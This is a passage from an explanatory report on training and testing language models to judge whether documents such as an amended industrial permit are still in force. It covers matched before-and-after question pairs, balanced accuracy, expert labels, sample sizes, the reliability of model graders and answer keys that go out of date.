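The method improved every result, but accuracy stayed low. For comparison, picking at random among the three documents that offer an answer would be right a third of the time. Accuracy may be low partly because the grading considers only the first sentence of each answer. In one published example, ordinary decoding produced a sentence noting a discrepancy between the documents, and this was marked wrong even though a buyer would often want to know about it.

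The test also provides little evidence about whether the model uses dates. The model doesn't receive the documents' date labels. At least 786 of the 1,136 outdated documents in the larger version mention their own date in the text, but none of the correct documents do, so the model usually can't compare their dates. Li and colleagues don't report a separate score for outdated documents, so the gains could come entirely from rejecting false or irrelevant ones.

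There is no reason to expect this method to recognise an expired rule. Harrow Lane's permit and its amendment each contain a clear answer to a question about the tonnage limit, so both would get high confidence scores. With five documents, the method also took roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as normal decoding.

### Building before-and-after pairs

A model is more likely to learn to use dates if training penalizes it for ignoring them. Ahmed and colleagues built their test from pairs of questions with the same documents and wording but different dates, one before a statement's end date and one after. Developers could use the same design for training. In the following examples for Harrow Lane, the input always includes both the permit and the amendment.

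| Question | Date of question | Right answer | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the tonnage limit? | 30 June 2026 | 12,000 | Use the newest document |
| What is the tonnage limit? | 1 July 2026 | 7,000 | Use the longest document |
| Which noise rules apply? | 1 December 2026 | Those in the 2022 permit | Ignore any document that has an amendment |
| What was the limit in 2025? | 1 December 2026 | 12,000 | Use the limit in force today |

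Training data must include old documents that still apply. If the newest document is right for 90% of the training questions, a model that always chooses it can gain little by learning to use dates. If half the questions ask about the time before a change and half about the time after it, always choosing the newest document earns only 50% of the reward. It earns nothing if the questions are paired, one about each period, and the reward requires both answers to be right.

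The stricter reward works only if the model sometimes answers both questions correctly. Suppose it always gets the later question right but chooses the old limit for the earlier question only 5% of the time. In 16 attempts at the pair, it has a 56% chance of getting both right at least once, and training can reinforce any such success. If it never chooses the old limit, the developer should start with a separate reward for each question or with worked examples.

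The pairs also suit preference training. On 30 June, the preferred answer is 12,000 and the rejected one is 7,000, and on 1 July the reverse is true. Each answer is preferred once and rejected once, so the model can't improve just by favouring longer answers. In Zhang and colleagues' *KnowPO*, Baichuan2 followed useful passages 81% of the time when the preferred and rejected answers in its training data were matched in length, but only 54% when they weren't.

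One record of a legal change can produce several kinds of questions. The prompts in *LexKairos* (2026), a test about the history of laws, ask when a law took effect, which version was valid, and whether a law was in force on a given date. Training on all three would let a model practice the separate steps as well as the final answer. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* suggests using timestamps and citation networks to track when court decisions and medical evidence were valid.

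The training data should also separate the date of a rule from the date of the file that contains it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* keeps the question's date and two versions of a text fixed and changes only the texts' supposed collection dates. As the title indicates, this can change the model's answer. If Harrow Lane's seller scans the 2022 permit again in November 2026, the new file date shouldn't lead the model to treat the old limit as current. A developer could add random collection dates to both documents and keep the right answer the same.

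Finally, some examples should contain the permit without the amendment. The documents then don't show that the limit has changed, so a good answer would give 12,000 tonnes as the permit's figure and recommend checking for amendments. These examples should be paired with others in which an up-to-date register shows that the permit hasn't changed, or the model will learn to attach the same warning to every answer.

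## Designing a test of judgement rather than recall

Before-and-after pairs can also test a model, as long as the model hasn't trained on them. They are needed because popular long-document tests mostly measure whether a model can find or remember a fact. A model can do very well on those tests and still leave out Harrow Lane's lawsuit or apply the old tonnage limit.

### What the common tests measure

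The needle-in-a-haystack test in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides a sentence that gives a secret passphrase of five random letters and digits. The passphrase is new each time, so the model can't have memorised it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a successful answer as a "copy-paste operation".

*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) calls the basic test "largely saturated", meaning that recent models score close to the maximum. One design in the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) finds needles almost perfectly in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Such scores are easy to overinterpret. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) warns that the task is contrived, but still concludes from the results that the model is suitable for legal document review. For the Harrow Lane file, a perfect score would suggest that a model can report the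 limit in the amendment when asked for it, but the buyer's lawyers may not know that there is an amendment to ask about.

Some harder versions of the needle-in-a-haystack test remove shortcuts. *Beyond Reward Engineering* rewords the needle so that it shares no keywords with the question. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the model must cite the sentences that support its answer, and in one variant a second needle contradicts common knowledge. But the question in each version still specifies what to look for.

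Ordinary question-answering tests compare an answer with a key. A correct answer may come from the documents, from training data or from a lucky guess. Even if the model read the documents carefully, its answer of "7,000 tonnes" to a question about the limit doesn't show that it would have warned the buyer.

### Fixing the decision and the date

A test of judgement should start from a decision. The tester specifies who is deciding, the options and the date. For Harrow Lane, the tester could set the date as 1 December 2026 and ask whether the buyer should go ahead at $40 million or renegotiate.

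A program can mark the answer if the model chooses from a fixed list of options. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models apply written criteria to a request, approve or deny it, and give a one-sentence reason. Written criteria make the right answer clearer, but they can also remove the need for judgement. If the Harrow Lane prompt said to renegotiate whenever the limit is below 10,000 tonnes, the model would only have to compare two numbers. It is better to include the buyer's offer in the file and let the model notice that the offer assumes 10,000 tonnes.

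### One item in four versions

The tester then writes versions of the file that differ only in the details that determine the answer. Suppose the permit allows 12,000 tonnes a year and has two amendments. Amendment 1 changes the noise monitoring, and amendment 2 lowers the tonnage limit. In November 2026, the regulator cancels one of the amendments with immediate effect. The tester varies the limit set by amendment 2 and which amendment the regulator cancels.

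| New limit in amendment 2 | Cancelled amendment | Amendment 2 is | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tonnes | 1 (noise) | Material and current | Renegotiate |
| 11,000 tonnes | 1 (noise) | Immaterial and current | Go ahead |
| 7,000 tonnes | 2 (tonnage) | Material but superseded | Go ahead |
| 11,000 tonnes | 2 (tonnage) | Immaterial and superseded | Go ahead |

"Material" here means the amendment would change the decision if it still applied. The four files have nearly the same length and wording, so a model can't get the answer from a file's length or an alarming phrase.

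The tester could instead keep the documents fixed and change the date of the question, as Ahmed and colleagues did. This works well for questions about which limit applies today, but less well for questions about whether to buy, because a buyer who knows that a 7,000-tonne limit will end in a month can reasonably go ahead.

A model that ignores both amendments always goes ahead, so it is right in three of the four versions, or 75%. A model that attends only to dates renegotiates whenever amendment 2 is in force. It is wrong only when the current limit is 11,000 tonnes, so it also scores 75%. Balanced accuracy separates the two by giving equal weight to both decisions:

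*balanced accuracy = ½ × (share right where the decision should change + share right where it should not).*

The model that ignores the amendments scores ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%, and the model that uses only dates scores ½ × (1 + 2/3), or 83%.

| What the model does | Versions right | Balanced accuracy | Items with all four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the amendments | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Attends only to dates | 75% | 83% | 0% |
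| Attends only to the size of the limit | 75% | 83% | 0% |
| Always renegotiates | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Makes both judgements | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that makes only one of the two judgements can still reach a balanced accuracy of 83%, which sounds good. The last column shows the problem but penalises occasional slips heavily. A model that gets each version right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right for only 81% of items. It is therefore worth reporting both scores and the error rate for each version. The model is neglecting materiality if most errors occur when the current limit is 11,000 tonnes, and dates if most occur when the 7,000-tonne limit has been cancelled.

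In half the items, the default should be to renegotiate, so that a model that tends to approve purchases doesn't score better than it deserves. For example, the original permit might allow only 7,000 tonnes, while a current amendment raises the limit to 12,000.

Shah and colleagues found a similar one-sided habit in a model when they piloted their test with internet standards. Qwen2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 answers that cited a replaced standard, comparable to the leading models. But it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that correctly cited the same standards on a date before the replacement. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to 5. Without the matched, earlier-dated versions, the model would have looked competent at judging dates.

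Another useful version removes the evidence to check whether the model declines to answer without it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The answerable files contain the supporting passage and nine others, while the unanswerable files contain ten other passages. None of those ten come from the same part of the source as the supporting passage, because a neighbouring passage might reveal the answer. Anyone who removes amendment 2 from the Harrow Lane file should likewise check whether any other document mentions the new limit.

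### Collecting expert labels

Experts may disagree about the right decisions in the table, even though they look obvious. A cautious lawyer might want to renegotiate even after the regulator cancels amendment 2, because a regulator that has lowered the limit once may do it again. At least two experts should therefore decide each version independently, before they see any model's answer, and write down their reasons.

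The tester should keep every expert's label, since experts often disagree about importance. If five lawyers split three to two, a model that sides with the minority hasn't clearly made a mistake, so the tester should report disputed items separately from clear ones. Wrong labels also do more damage in this design than in an ordinary test. If each label independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, almost a fifth of the four-version items will contain at least one wrong label.

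*What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) shows how models can help find bad test questions. Alam's benchmark, Probity, has 470 items about clauses in venture-financing documents, and one person wrote the whole answer key. On seven items, at least 11 of the 12 model versions tested agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. Alam reread these questions and found that each had two defensible readings. For example, one extract gave prices from two share issues, and the question didn't specify which issue it was about. Alam removed all seven items, which raised the models' measured accuracy. This check can't find errors that the models share with the key.

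For the same reason, Alam didn't let models write the answer key. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* is exposed to shared errors because some of its labels are DeepSeek's decisions. In a second study, about Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, Shah and colleagues used an AI-assisted key that failed their quality checks. They therefore based their main conclusions on the standards, for which the publisher records every replacement.

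### How many items to use

Suppose a model gets all four versions right for 45 of 50 items. Its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 79% to 96%. For a model that gets 40 items right, the interval runs from 67% to 89%, so the intervals overlap. With 360 correct out of 400, the interval narrows to between 87% and 93%.

Fifty items in four versions each produce 200 answers, but these aren't 200 independent observations, because the versions of an item share almost all their text. Shah and colleagues therefore count document replacements, not model calls.

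Comparing two conditions on the same items makes better use of a small sample. Shah and colleagues tested each model on 24 replaced standards with and without a faulty record. Even if every change goes in the same direction, at least six answers have to change to reach the usual 5% significance level. The probability of six changes all going the same way by chance is 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3%, compared with 6% for five changes.

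Results can also depend on which items the tester chooses. In the pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1 of 11 correct detections when it received a record with missing links. In the main test, with mostly different links missing, it lost 8 of 17.

Very easy items add little information. In Probity, each model version answered every item 20 times, and all 20 answers were right for 86% of the pairs of model version and item. Only about 2% of pairs had between 30% and 70% of answers right, so the benchmark could show little about whether answers are stable. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* selects requests that the model approves in 25% to 75% of attempts. This makes small effects easier to detect, but accuracy on these requests doesn't describe accuracy on ordinary ones. In a comparison of several models, this selection could also put the model used to choose the items at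 a disadvantage.

### Checking the grader

A program can mark a choice between two options, but a full report usually needs a person or another model to grade it. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests model graders on ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers based on supplied documents. Graders should prefer a refusal only when the documents don't contain the information. If that doesn't settle the choice, they should compare the answers on faithfulness to the documents, then completeness, then conciseness.

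Each grader sees every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and succeeds only if it chooses the better answer both times. Random choices would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives results for the question-answering pairs. SFRJudge-70B is a model trained specifically for grading.

| Better answer | o1 | GPT-4o | SFRJudge-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an answerable question | 96.0% | 64.0% | 87.6% |
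| Refuses an unanswerable question | 48.4% | 52.0% | 32.4% |
| Is more faithful to the documents | 84.4% | 68.0% | 60.8% |
| Is more complete | 48.4% | 39.6% | 40.8% |
| Is more concise | 15.3% | 12.9% | 44.7% |

OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 55.3% across all the pairs. It was good at recognising unfaithful answers but much worse at noticing incomplete ones, as a judge must do to catch a report that omits the lawsuit. On conciseness, o1 and GPT-4o did worse than random because they tended to prefer longer answers.

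Some correct verdicts had the wrong reasons. GPT-4o checked the explanations of six other graders, and requiring the right reason lowered their scores by about 20 percentage points on average. Combining the votes of three graders rarely beat the best of the three, and asking one grader ten times made little difference.

These graders date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be much better. In 2026, Franzone and colleagues tested 14 open models on the same benchmark and found that they were only slightly better than chance before extra training. But those models have at most 27 billion weights, and most were scored by which answer they assigned a higher probability, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would do if it explained its verdict.

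Another way to test graders is to compare their rankings of whole systems with official ones. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auto-Judge* with three of TREC's 2025 evaluations. On a score based on vital facts, rankings by Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had correlations of 0.49 and 0.51 with the official ranking. If there are no ties, they put about three quarters of pairs of systems in the right order. A simple formula based on matching words and length reached 0.26. The models were prompted to judge general relevance, which may explain part of the mismatch. On a task about assessing the credibility of news articles, the formula's ranking was closer to the official one than either model's.

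Matched versions can test a grader too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model write one answer that met a medical criterion and one that violated it. The grader, Qwen2.5 7B, changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 17% to 32% of cases. A small model wrote the answers and reversed criteria, and its mistakes may explain some of the failures. For the Harrow Lane item, an expert could write a correct and an incorrect report for each version. A reliable grader would accept the four correct reports and reject the four incorrect ones.

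The test should also require the grader to state what is wrong with an answer. Given both standards, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that correctly cited the newer standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22. None of these objections concerned the standard's date or status. Counting every objection would have made both models look unreliable at judging whether a standard still applied.

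Asking the model for the supporting passage is another check. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) compared the passages that models marked as relevant in Wikipedia articles with those that people had highlighted. The models struggled most when only a small part of a long article was relevant. The sentence about the lawsuit in Harrow Lane's board minutes is this kind of passage.

### Excerpts that leave out the evidence

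Testers often shorten documents to save money or fit a model's input limit. In Probity, a person read each complete filing and wrote the answer, while the models saw only an excerpt. Alam's audit flagged 36 of the 470 items. In 17 of them, the excerpt lacked the evidence, so the model had no fair way to answer. In another 17, the excerpt contained the necessary numbers, but the model had to calculate the answer from them. The labels for the other two could not be traced to a source.

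Alam called an answer unstable if a model didn't repeat it in all 20 runs. This happened for 34% of the combinations of model and item where the evidence was missing, compared with 9% for items that passed the audit. The missing evidence may have caused the instability, but an experiment didn't confirm this. When Alam cut new excerpts of the same length that included the evidence for 10 of the items, instability fell from 27% to 21%. The drop could be due to chance, and it missed the target of 16% that Alam had set in advance. Whatever caused the instability, the original items were faulty because a test shouldn't mark a model on evidence it never received.

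A faulty excerpt would be especially harmful in the four-version item. If it left out the November notice, the cancelled amendment would look current. A model that read the file carefully would then recommend renegotiating because of the 7,000-tonne limit, and be marked wrong. The tester should therefore list every passage the decision depends on, including the buyer's assumption of 10,000 tonnes, and have a program check that the model receives them all.

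Such checks can fail as well. An early version of Alam's program looked for documents under the wrong names and never opened the sources for 150 items. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn that hidden details of a program can produce an audit's conclusions. They examined only two models and five safety benchmarks, but none of their results passed all their checks. A simple precaution is to run the program on a few files with known faults and a few without.

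Real files also have gaps, and a tester may want to keep them. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives models audit documents with irrelevant files and missing information, but its rubrics don't grade the parts that the missing information affects. This is fair to the models, but they get no credit for noticing what is missing. A test for buyers should give that credit, since a lawyer who knows a document is missing can ask the seller for it.

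### Answer keys that go out of date

An answer key can be correct when it is published and wrong two years later. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, describe a test from 2023 whose key lists China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. They checked five popular question-answering benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions were outdated by July 2025. On 17% to 24% of these questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that counted as wrong under the old key.

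A reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper pointed out that most questions in these benchmarks aren't time-sensitive, so outdated answers make up only 0.8% to 8.8% of each benchmark. This objection is fair for general tests, but in a test of whether documents still apply, nearly every question is time-sensitive, so the higher range is the better warning.

Updating the answers is cheap but imperfect. Jiang and colleagues spent $49.53 searching for current answers to 798 questions. When people checked a sample of answers from the same process, about 90% matched the evidence it had found. Some answer keys that appear outdated may therefore be correct.

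One of the benchmarks, BoolQ, supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than the old answer key. With the passages, they matched the old key more often, by 12 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues see this as outdated text misleading the model, but the model is right to follow a passage if the question is about the time the passage was written. The questions are undated, so they could be about either that time or the present.

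Giving every question a date solves most of this problem. The limit that applied to Harrow Lane on 1 December 2026 will still be the right answer in 2030. But once a test is public, developers may include it in training data, and later models could remember the answers. Farzi and colleagues delay publishing the official scores for this reason. A tester can also keep some items private and create new ones by changing names, dates and quantities. Experts would have to check the new labels, because changing a quantity can change whether a fact is material. For example, an 11,000-tonne limit is immaterial only while the buyer plans to coat less than that.
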